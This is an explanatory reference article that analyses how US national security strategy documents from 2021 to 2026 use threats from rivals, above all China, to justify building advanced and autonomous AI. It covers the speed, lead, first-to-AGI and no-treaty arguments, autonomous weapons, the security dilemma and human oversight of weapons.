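# How United States national security strategy documents use adversary threats to justify advanced and autonomous AI

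## The argument from adversary threats, and the documents that make it

Since 2021, US commissions, presidents and a cabinet department have published strategy documents on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The documents come from both parties and recommend very different amounts of caution, but they all argue that the United States must build more powerful AI because its rivals, above all China, have it or soon will. Some call for AI that is more capable, and others also call for AI that acts with less human direction.

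The executive summary of the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, makes this argument plainly. It expects hostile states to attack with drone swarms, missiles, and AI-enabled cyber attacks and disinformation. It says that human operators would not be able to keep up without help from machines, and that defending without AI against adversaries operating at machine speed would be "an invitation to disaster". It concludes that the government must adopt AI for defence quickly and responsibly.

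### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A rival has a certain capability, or will have it.
2. The United States cannot defend itself without that capability or a better one.
3. No alternative is enough, whether agreed limits, ordinary defences or more limited AI.
4. Therefore the United States must build the capability.

Someone who accepts all of this sees the capability as a *defensive necessity*, something the state must build because adversaries have it or will have it and nothing less would protect the state.

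The claim that a government must build a capability depends on the claim that the alternatives are inadequate. A threat gives the government a reason to build a capability that would help against it, but other considerations, such as the cost, the danger that the system fails, or the rival's response, can outweigh that reason. Someone whose street has had burglaries has a reason to buy a guard dog, but she has to buy one only if better locks and an alarm would not keep thieves out.

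Steps 2 and 3 are worth keeping apart because they call for different evidence, even though step 2, read strictly, makes step 3 seem redundant. A country that "cannot" defend itself without something has no alternative. An analyst can show that AI would help a great deal against a drone swarm by studying swarms and human reaction times, but showing that nothing else would work requires comparing AI with a ban, jamming, and software that only advises a human gunner. In the passage about machine speed, the commissioners compared defence with AI to one alternative, human operators without AI. That comparison is enough to support some AI in an assisting role. Justifying a larger role requires further comparisons, and the commissioners considered one other alternative, a ban on autonomous weapons, elsewhere in their report.

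A defence also does not have to resemble the attack. The same commissioners recommended ordinary defences against two threats that AI makes worse. They asked for a task force and a 24-hour operations centre to counter foreign disinformation, and for better-secured government databases and closer screening of foreign investment to protect Americans' data from theft.

### Four versions of the argument

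Authors fill in the steps in different ways. The names used here for the resulting versions are this reference's own shorthand, not official terms.

The *speed argument* is that humans cannot react fast enough to AI-enabled attacks, so machines must take part in the defence. The warning about machine speed is the typical example. The argument is about reaction time, so it applies to a missile already in flight or malware already spreading through a network, but hardly to a decision that a military staff has weeks to prepare.

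The *lead argument* is that American security depends on staying ahead of rivals in AI generally, whatever the particular threat. President Biden made it in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warning that a government slow to use AI risked losing ground to "strategic competitors", the usual official term for rival great powers and above all for China. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials under President Trump made the broader claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. The argument has no natural stopping point, since a country that is ahead today can always fall behind later.

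The *first-to-AGI argument* is that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains a decisive advantage, so the United States must be first. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known official call to act on this argument is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which recommends a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The report also says, of key technologies in general, that the country in the lead will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where being first brings an advantage.

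The first-to-AGI argument assumes that whoever comes second has little hope of catching up, whereas a country that loses an ordinary lead can win it back. Not everyone who takes the Chinese threat seriously shares this strong assumption. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, urged policymakers not to settle for either "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". Its recommendations include diplomatic channels with China that put AGI on the agenda, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A government that could copy or steal the technology would have a fallback if it lost the race, which makes winning look less necessary.

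The *no-treaty argument* is a supporting claim that agreed limits are no alternative, because rivals would cheat and nobody could verify compliance. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took a position close to this when it described a global prohibition of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons as "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". Doubts about cheating and inspection concern only the first of these objections, since a ban could be perfectly verifiable and still harm American interests. Even if no treaty would work, two of the alternatives listed in step 3 would remain: ordinary defences and more limited AI.

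The documents often combine these versions. The 2021 executive summary includes the speed argument, the lead argument and the rejection of a ban in only eight pages. It helps to assess the versions separately, because evidence for one does little to support another. For example, the fact that people are too slow to shoot down a swarm has no bearing on whether the United States needs the world's largest AI industry.

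### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes to defend itself make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. One government buys missiles because it is afraid of its neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and buys more missiles of its own, which the first government then takes as confirmation of its fears.

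This matters because step 1 of the argument treats the rival's capability as something that will exist whatever the United States does. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributed China's investment in AI and other emerging technologies partly to the pursuit of economic growth and the ambition to become a superpower. It also cited China's wish to be self-sufficient in "chokepoint" technologies, in a world that Chinese leaders see as increasingly hostile, and to prepare for a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan. American restraint would do little to reduce the threat if ambition is the main driver, but if fear is, part of the threat is a response to American conduct, and a larger American programme may increase it.

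A state in a security dilemma can be right to arm even when it knows that its rival will arm in response. But it then has to count that response as a drawback of arming, and agreed limits have a value that they would not have against a rival who was going to build regardless. The 2021 commissioners accepted some of this reasoning. They thought that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could raise the risk of unintended escalation, and they wanted to discuss that risk with competitors.

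### Advanced AI and autonomous AI

*Advanced AI* means the most capable AI systems of their time, whether or not they act without human direction. *Autonomous AI* means AI that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a human approving each step. The documents often call for both together, and the two are easy to confuse.

An AI system can be advanced without being autonomous. An intelligence agency might use the world's best language model to summarise ten thousand intercepted messages, but the model only produces text for an analyst, who checks the important passages and decides what to report. An AI agent on a military network is autonomous if it detects an intruder, cuts off the infected machines and rewrites the firewall rules before anyone on duty notices, even if the model behind it is modest. An *autonomous weapon system* is a narrower category, covering weapons that,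 once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The argument for staying ahead of China therefore supports advanced AI but does not by itself support autonomous AI. The United States could lead in models, chips and talent and still require a person to approve every consequential action. Justifying autonomy requires the further claim that waiting for approval would be dangerous. The speed argument supports this claim, but only for tasks where seconds count.

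The documents differ considerably in how they treat autonomous AI. President Biden wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, but in the same memorandum he listed "system autonomy" among the risks for which the Commerce Department should assess the most capable models. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, included projects for both advanced and autonomous AI in its AI strategy. One gives leading models to about three million civilian and military personnel, who can review the output before acting on it. Another develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). People have time to review an agent's work when planning a campaign, but they may not in the last moments of a kill chain, and it is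 unclear from the phrase "decision support" who makes the decision.

### The five documents and their legal force

These documents differ in authority. Two of them are advice from commissions that Congress created, and only two contain orders that officials have to follow.

| Document | Date | Author | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Report | March 2021 | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | President and Congress | None: advice from a commission |
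| National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) | 24 October 2024 | President Biden, White House | Cabinet members and agency heads | Presidential directive: binds executive agencies, within existing law |
| 2024 Report to Congress | 19 November 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress | None: recommendations for legislation and other action |
| America's AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | White House | Federal agencies and the public | None of its own: agencies act under their existing powers |
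| AI Strategy for the Department of War | 9 January 2026 | Secretary of War, Department of War | Senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders, agency directors | Binds the department; cannot override statutes |

The two commissions can only make recommendations. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI for that purpose through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, as HSToday reported. Its members proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Only Congress could appropriate that money, so the commissioners put draft legislative language in an appendix. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a legislative-branch body that has existed since 2000 and reports to Congress every year on the security implications of trade with China. All twelve members voted for the 2024 report and its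 32 recommendations. The first is the AGI programme, which would exist only if Congress established and funded it.

A presidential memorandum, by contrast, gives orders to federal agencies. President Biden's told the heads of departments and agencies what they "shall" do, in many cases within 90 or 180 days, and they have to comply as far as statutes and budgets allow. It mostly does not bind private companies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the memorandum as applying primarily to government, and the safety testing that the memorandum offers to AI developers is voluntary. A later president can also undo such a directive without Congress's approval. President Trump rescinded the executive order under which Biden had issued the memorandum.

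The AI Action Plan also came from the White House but has less legal force. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They described its contents as policy goals and recommendations, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery calls the goals nonbinding in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. Many of the recommendations name a lead agency, which has to rely on its existing authority. For example, the plan could not strike down state AI laws, so it recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary federal money.

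The Pentagon's strategy is the most direct of the five but covers the narrowest area. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued it on 9 January 2026 with two companion memoranda and gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. Much of it consists of orders beginning "I direct", which his subordinates must carry out. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which rests partly on the authority of the departmental one, illustrates how such orders are passed down. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told his own leaders that success in executing it was "not optional". Hegseth also set up a monthly board that can waive requirements blocking AI projects, but only "non-statutory" ones, so it cannot override laws passed by Congress. AI companies are outside his chain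 of command, so he ordered that contracts for AI services include terms permitting "any lawful use", though a company that objects can decline the contract.

Part of the case is classified. President Biden's memorandum has a classified annex that partly covers countering adversaries' use of AI, Hegseth's has one on special initiatives, and the U.S.-China commissioners heard classified briefings as well as public testimony. Outsiders can therefore check only the reasons officials have given publicly, and cannot tell whether the secret evidence about rivals is stronger or weaker than the published evidence.

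## The National Security Commission on AI, 2021: defending against attacks at machine speed

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. The law required its members to study national competitiveness, research, the workforce, data standards, the risks of military use and ethical concerns, according to NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report. They submitted that report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote (Datanami, 2021), and in it they made both the speed argument and the lead argument.

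### The commissioners and their conflicts of interest

Members of Congress nominated twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Department of Commerce one. Tom Simonite's Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) put the commission's estimated budget at $5 million a year and its staff at 26.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. A Republican congressman nominated Schmidt and a Democratic senator nominated Work, according to NSCAI's list of members. Four other members held senior posts at large technology companies. Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services and was about to become head of Amazon, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. The rest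 included academics, investors and a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The reason is clear in chapter 2. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, the official summary of that chapter, urges the Pentagon to adopt proven commercial AI and to arrange computing and storage in advance from "a pool of vetted cloud providers". Chapter 11 covers ways to accelerate domestic AI innovation, including with federal money. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, but so do Amazon and Oracle, and VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Jassy or Catz.

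Critics thought that two abstentions did not solve the problem. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed out in *Playing Both Sides* that the executives' companies regularly compete for defence contracts. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, disputed in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security* that the commission was independent at all. An article in Newsio (2022) argued that Schmidt, through his own investments, was potentially positioning himself to profit from promising young AI companies while he had enormous influence over federal AI policy. It also noted that the House passed a bill in 2010 to bar people with conflicts of interest from such commissions, but the bill died in the Senate.

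These conflicts do not make the speed argument wrong, because a missile's flight time does not depend on who writes the report. They matter more where readers have to trust the commissioners' judgement, such as on how much money is enough, how fast the Pentagon should buy, and whether something cheaper would do. Outsiders also had a limited view of the early deliberations. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that the commissioners held their first live-streamed meeting in July 2020, after a federal court had required them to open their meetings and regularly publish their records.

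### Why people would be too slow

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence devoted only two sentences of its executive summary to its warning of an "invitation to disaster" and the four threats it cited: cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missiles.

NSCAI's January 2021 *Draft Final Report* gives the reasoning more fully. The commissioners predicted that AI would cut the time for decisions from minutes to seconds, increase the scale of attacks and "tax the limits of human cognition". They imagined AI coordinating several machines, possibly hypersonic, on land, at sea and in the air as they made thousands of manoeuvres a second. They wrote that the best human operator could not defend against such an attack.

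This passage does not distinguish between three reasons a person might fail to stop an attack: she may have too little time, too many things to deal with at once, or an attack too complicated to follow. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring more people helps when there is too much to do, but it does not make anyone react faster.

Cyber attacks are difficult to stop partly because of their speed and number. An analyst can study a malicious program and send a description of it to other networks so that they can block it. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a summary of the report's first chapter, predicts malware that mutates into thousands of forms once inside a computer system, which would make the analyst's description out of date almost immediately. The summary calls for defences that share warnings at machine speed, detect unusual behaviour and contain the malware.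 Automation is reasonable here, since malware can spread quickly and an administrator can usually reconnect a machine that the defensive software has cut off by mistake.

But the commission also acknowledged that adversaries do not need AI to carry out widespread cyber attacks. It cited an industry estimate that mutating malware already accounted for more than 90% of malicious executable files, so AI would be making an existing problem worse. It also conceded that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". An insecure hospital scanner, for example, must be patched or replaced even if the hospital's software can detect intruders quickly. For the present threat, the commission told Congress to keep carrying out the recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an earlier advisory body on cyber defence.

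Reaction time matters much less for disinformation. The commissioners worried that an AI system could send a million people different messages, each based on the recipient's online life and emotional state, whereas a twentieth-century propagandist sent them all the same one. A moderator can judge one of these messages in a minute, but she cannot read them all, and she may not be able to tell a forged video from a real one. Software that sorts and flags posts would help with the volume. The commissioners recommended research into detecting forgeries, and also ways to certify where a photograph or video came from, using encryption and watermarks. Certification does not depend on reacting quickly because it works before anyone sees a forgery.

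A drone swarm leaves defenders little time because it has so many drones. Suppose fifty small drones fly at 30 metres a second and a crew first sees them three kilometres away. The drones arrive in 100 seconds, which gives the crew two seconds for each one. A second crew would double that to four seconds, but the attacker can send another fifty drones. People could defend against a few drones without AI, but it would get harder as the number grew. In the draft, the commissioners said that China was investing in swarming drones to contest American naval supremacy.

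### A missile approaching a ship

Missiles are the clearest case of an attack at machine speed. The US Navy has two well-known systems for defending ships against them. Aegis links powerful radars to interceptor missiles, which can hit a target many kilometres away. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun for the last moments before impact, when other defences have missed. Crews can set either system to fire automatically.

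Suppose a missile flies 5 metres above the sea at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. Because the earth curves, a ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away, which leaves the ship about 93 seconds to respond. If the ship's gun can hit the missile only within the last 1.5 kilometres, it has 5 seconds to do so. A missile three times as fast would leave the ship about 31 seconds and the gun less than 2.

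Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to look at the screen, recognise the missile as hostile and give the order to fire. If he first sees the missile when it comes within reach of the gun, it hits the ship before he has finished. Requiring a person to approve each burst would make the gun useless, so the speed argument is right about Phalanx. The argument is less decisive for the interceptors. Against the slower missile, the officer still has 83 seconds after giving the order. Against the faster one, he has used a third of the available time, and the interceptor still has to reach the target. Whether to require approval for interceptors depends on the kind of missile, how many are coming and how likely the radar is to mistake something else for a missile.

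Even with Phalanx, people make the important decision earlier. The captain chooses whether to switch the gun to automatic, and can do so when an attack is likely and no friendly aircraft are near. The gun then carries out a narrow task against an object with nobody in it. The argument does not extend to the decision to sail into dangerous waters or to retaliate against the country that fired. Officers have hours or days to make the first decision and usually at least some minutes to make the second, and a mistake in either could start a war.

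The example also does little to show that the defence needs advanced AI. The navy installed Phalanx on ships decades before the current generation of AI, and NSCAI noted in its chapter on autonomous weapons that American weapons had used autonomous functions for "more than eight decades". Better AI might help a ship tell decoys from warheads, or decide which of forty incoming drones to shoot first. That is a good reason to buy it, but it is a claim about accuracy and coordination, which the navy would have to test against better radars, guns and jamming.

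Finding and hitting a target allows more time than the last seconds of a missile's flight but less than the planning of a campaign. *AI and Warfare*, NSCAI's official summary of the third chapter, describes how a sensor's data passes through a series of people before it reaches a platform that can shoot, and calls for AI to automate some of the intermediate stages. Speed helps because a mobile launcher may have driven away by the time anyone fires. The enemy's pace sets this deadline, whereas the physics of a missile in flight sets the deadline for Phalanx. Each side can therefore shorten the other's deadline by speeding up, as in a security dilemma, and neither ends up with more time to think.

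### How much autonomy the commissioners wanted

The executive summary's claims about autonomy are fairly modest. The commissioners said that human operators would need "the assistance of AI-enabled machines", which suggests that people would remain the operators. In the chapter on warfare, they expected many military uses of AI to "complement, rather than supplant" human roles, with AI helping soldiers perceive, understand and decide.

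In the same chapter, though, the commissioners went further. They wanted new concepts of operations to allow for people delegating "increasingly complex tasks" to AI-enabled systems. In the near term, they proposed to manage this through mission command, the military principle that a commander explains the goal and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They thought this human-centred approach should remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

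Mission command is an odd safeguard for machines because it relies on subordinates understanding the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant who knows why the colonel wants a bridge destroyed can hold off if the enemy has already abandoned the area and destroying it is now pointless. An AI system given only the instruction to destroy the bridge may carry on. Mission command also gives subordinates more freedom, so it limits machines only if commanders decide carefully which tasks to hand over. In the chapter's summary, the commissioners did not set a general limit on which tasks commanders could give to machines, and they dealt with the rules for autonomous weapons separately.

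Schmidt and Work went further in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, writing that the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without "ubiquitous AI capabilities and new warfighting paradigms". This is a much broader claim than that people need a machine's help against a swarm. Few jobs in a large military require reacting within seconds. The commissioners also wanted the intelligence agencies to try to automate many tasks fully by 2030, as VentureBeat reported. A machine that reads faster is useful to an analyst, but she seldom has to react as quickly as someone defending against a missile.

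Part of the explanation is that the commissioners used "speed" to mean both how fast the government adopts technology and how fast a system acts. In the draft they complained that the US government "still operates at human speed not machine speed", and described outdated purchasing rules, weak data practices and too few digital workers. They were right that slow procurement can leave soldiers with old equipment. But a department can also speed up its purchases of systems that keep a person in charge, so the need for faster purchasing does not show that a system should act by itself. In the same draft they quoted a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that some AI systems were brittle and that all needed rigorous testing.

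### Staying ahead of China

Much of the report argues that the United States could lose its lead in AI, a concern that does not depend on how quickly humans can react to an attack. In the executive summary, the commissioners warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if current trends continued, and that the American military could lose its technical advantage in the same period. They also said that advances in AI build on themselves and give "significant first-mover advantages". Schmidt was more measured in person, saying that the United States was ahead, "but they are catching up" (Defense One, 2021).

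The claim about first movers partly conflicts with another part of the report, where Schmidt and Work described AI as often open-source and "diffusing rapidly". That was why they expected criminals and terrorists to use it too. If rivals can download what the leader has built, being first is less of an advantage. The commissioners could reply that only older tools spread easily, since they also observed that the most advanced systems required vast amounts of data and computing power. The first-mover advantage would then exist only at the frontier. But some of the attackers in the speed argument use cheap drones and widely available software, which a frontier lead does not stop them from getting.

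To keep the lead, the commissioners recommended doubling non-defence AI research funding every year, to $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. They also recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research, compared with about $1.5 billion at the time, although they cautioned that their estimates of existing spending had large margins of error. Schmidt and Work called the report's recommended $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment". They thought reviving American chip manufacturing would cost perhaps another $35 billion, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years.

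The speed argument cannot justify sums like these. A navy can estimate the cost of protecting its ships from missiles and compare it with the cost of losing them. It is much harder to estimate how much general research would keep a country ahead of China, because that depends on what China spends.

### AI-ready by 2025

The commissioners also set a 2025 deadline for the Pentagon to become "AI-ready", meaning that its personnel would have basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software needed to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The department was to build shared data systems, train its workforce and reform its budgeting. By the end of 2021, it was also to set performance goals for AI readiness and define a network connecting the services. The commissioners saw the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle.

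This definition sets no threshold, so it is hard to say exactly how far the department fell short. An official could count a soldier with a laptop and a chatbot as ready, or require AI in every exercise. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 suggests that much remained to be done. In it, Secretary Hegseth was still dealing with poor access to AI models and bureaucratic obstacles, both of which the commissioners had wanted the department to fix by 2025.

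The missed deadline counts against the most alarming reading of the speed argument, though it does not refute the argument itself. If the lack of ubiquitous AI had left the country defenceless by 2025, the consequences should have begun to show. More plausibly, the date was meant to make a slow department hurry, and the danger varied by threat.

### What outside groups asked for

Some of the commissioners' advice became law before they finished the final report. The defence legislation that Congress approved in December 2020 included 19 of the commission's recommendations, by its own count, Wired reported. One was for the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in more AI talent from technology companies. Another was for the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which aimed to expand military use of AI, to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.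 These changes to staffing and reporting lines may well have been sensible, but a legislator could support them without believing that humans are too slow for modern war.

Three research and advocacy organisations had asked the commissioners for more caution in September 2020. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence agreed that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its edge, but worried that political and military incentives would favour fast deployment over safety. They asked the Pentagon to reward people who found faults in AI systems before deployment. They also wanted each system to have a clear purpose before anyone built it.

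Like the speed argument, their most interesting objection starts from how fast automated systems can react. If systems on both sides can respond to each other in a fraction of a second, a mistake could turn into what they called a "flash war" before any official could intervene. They cited a war game by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. They therefore recommended emergency lines of communication with rival governments, international protocols for calming a crisis, human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, and regular talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies.

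The speed argument and this objection can both be right. A ship's gun that waits for permission may fire too late to stop an incoming missile, which is a reason to automate interception. But there is also a reason to keep people in charge of retaliation, since a network of weapons that shoots back without permission may start a war nobody intended. The commissioners accepted part of this concern and recommended that only people should authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

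Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, thought the finished report was probably the most important commission report since the one on the September 11 attacks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security told Simonite that the commission had produced a "very concrete, strategic plan" for technology policy. But Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the commissioners should have insisted on civil rights protections before agencies deployed the systems widely.

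### The speed argument in later military and security writing

Analysts of cyber defence still make the speed argument in much the same form. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends AI-enabled defences that monitor constantly and fix weaknesses before an adversary can exploit them. It also urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) treats continuous, AI-driven defence as a longer-term prospect. In the short term, its experts want better software and security practices, a faster response to threats and more sharing of intelligence. These priorities resemble the 2021 commissioners' advice to repair the infrastructure first.

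There is less agreement about how much cyber defence to automate. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the Center for a New American Security advised defenders to balance automation with human expertise and avoid relying on it too much. It also argued that choices about research and deployment can shift the balance between attackers and defenders, so AI will not inevitably favour either side. If so, governments have some influence over how fast and how dangerous the attacks become.

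Writers on military command still try to reconcile AI with mission command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* advises commanders to vary how much they centralise decisions to get the best combination of accuracy and speed. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College publication, opens with a scene in which AI sifts battlefield data and alerts a soldier named Shevchenko to an armoured column that has halted three kilometres away. The system suggests that the column may be preparing an artillery position. Shevchenko requests a strike, which lands moments later.

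In this scene, a person is in charge and the AI only assists, as the 2021 commissioners proposed. But Shevchenko acts on the alert without looking at the full video feeds or detailed reports, and so would have had little chance of noticing if the system had misread the column. The column had stopped, so there may well have been time to check.

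## The National Security Commission on AI, 2021: why it rejected a ban on autonomous weapons

A country that fears drone swarms can build its own or seek a global ban. The speed argument supports building them only if a ban could not be reached or would not work. The commissioners considered both possibilities in the fourth chapter of their final report. The chapter's official page, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, lists four judgments about these weapons and five recommendations for reducing their risks.

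### The four judgments

The commissioners began with international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. It requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the expected military gain. They judged that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises the use and the weapons have been properly designed and tested.

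The commissioners thought that better target recognition could help soldiers avoid hitting civilians. The full chapter cites a study of Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the incidents where American forces caused civilian casualties. That leaves much room for improvement, but it isn't evidence that a machine would make fewer mistakes than a soldier. The commissioners left human commanders to weigh civilian harm against military gain, and wanted a person to answer for whatever the weapon does.

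The commissioners thought that once a person had authorised an attack on "a target or group of targets", the weapon could carry out the rest without approval for each step. They worried that commanders who had to approve everything might turn to unguided weapons, which are less precise. The size of the group matters a great deal, though. An officer who authorises a strike on one tank has seen what is around it, but if she authorises strikes on every armoured vehicle in a valley for the next twelve hours, she cannot know whether a school bus will be beside one of them. The commissioners partly allowed for this, saying that a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need more frequent authorisation than one underwater or in space.

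The commission also judged that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and lawful. It pointed to legal reviews of new weapons, lawyers who advise commanders in the field, and a 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. It noted that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had listed the United States among eight countries that review new weapons and had shared their rules for these reviews. But the commission also wanted the Pentagon to adapt its testing for AI, so its confidence was partly in procedures that the Pentagon had yet to improve.

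The commission found little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures. Russia and China had published nothing like the American directive. Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in Syria, and China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The robots in Syria are fairly direct evidence of Russian risk-taking, but advertising is weak evidence of what a drone can do, and unpublished procedures may still be strict. If the commission was right that rivals' weapons are more dangerous, that is also a reason to want limits on them.

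Their last judgment was that the United States should not support a global prohibition of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

### Three grounds for rejecting a treaty

The commissioners first objected that there was still no agreed definition of the weapons to be banned. Governments had discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A vague definition could leave it unclear what a ban covered, and a broad one could include systems that the American military already used.

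Disagreement over how to define autonomous weapons makes negotiation harder, but it is probably not decisive. The Pentagon had defined them for its own directive. Governments disagree partly because each knows which definition would cover its own weapons, and bargaining can sometimes settle that kind of disagreement.

Verification is a harder problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. The commissioners reasoned that inspectors would need short-notice access to the weapons' code. No government would be likely to agree, because the inspectors might learn how to defeat the weapons.

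The commissioners also thought that a ban would damage American interests even if the other problems were solved. Commitments from states such as Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", while the United States and its allies would feel bound by theirs. They added that a treaty could divide the alliance, because allied forces would find it harder to fight together if allies joined and the United States did not. That problem would not arise, however, if the United States joined too.

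The worry about cheating has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little use for them, so it lost little by complying. Whether an unverifiable ban is a bad deal therefore depends on how much a country needs the weapon as well as whether its rivals cheat.

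The chapter contains the fullest version of the no-treaty argument. The executive summary gives only the conclusion that a ban is neither feasible nor in American interests, while the chapter gives reasons for both claims. Together with the judgment about rivals, these reasons supply much of step 3 in the argument from threats, which holds that agreed limits cannot replace American weapons because rivals will build autonomous weapons and their promises are worthless and impossible to check.

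But the commission argued only against a ban on all autonomous weapons. It said other agreements remained possible, including rules for specific technologies if inspectors could one day verify compliance. Its three objections also do not apply to the other alternatives in step 3, such as jamming or a gun that waits for an operator's approval.

### The case for restraint inside the same chapter

Part of the chapter reads like an argument for arms control. The commissioners warned that competition could push states to field new and untested systems quickly, and to favour designs that react faster and so leave people less time to oversee them. They also expected AI to speed up war, leaving less time to calm a crisis.

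The warning appears in the discussion of Russia and China, but American officials face the same competition. A general who believes a rival is about to deploy a swarm will want his own early, and cutting tests is an obvious way to save time. The commissioners' confidence in the Pentagon's procedures therefore depends on officials following them under the pressure the commissioners predicted.

The commissioners were also more hopeful about promises when they discussed nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise nuclear use, and to ask Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify these pledges, but the commissioners thought they could still help, because a government that believed the others were not automating their launch systems would have less reason to automate its own. They called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

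The name does not quite fit. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference. The commissioners were describing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| Game and choice | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
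|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: keep people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: automate | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: keep people in charge | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: automate | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps people in charge. In the assurance game, keeping people in charge has an expected score of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, and automating has an expected score of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Keeping people in charge is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half, so a pledge that raises a government's confidence from 40% to 60% changes its decision even without inspections. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping people in charge scores 2*p* + 1 and automating scores 2*p* + 2, so automating is better for every value of *p*.

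The best defence of treating the two kinds of weapon differently seems to be that a launch system that can start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner, so a government gains little by secretly building one, whereas it might win a battle with autonomous drones it had secretly kept. But some conventional weapons also endanger their owner. Those that retaliate automatically can drag it into a war, so pledges about them might help for the same reason.

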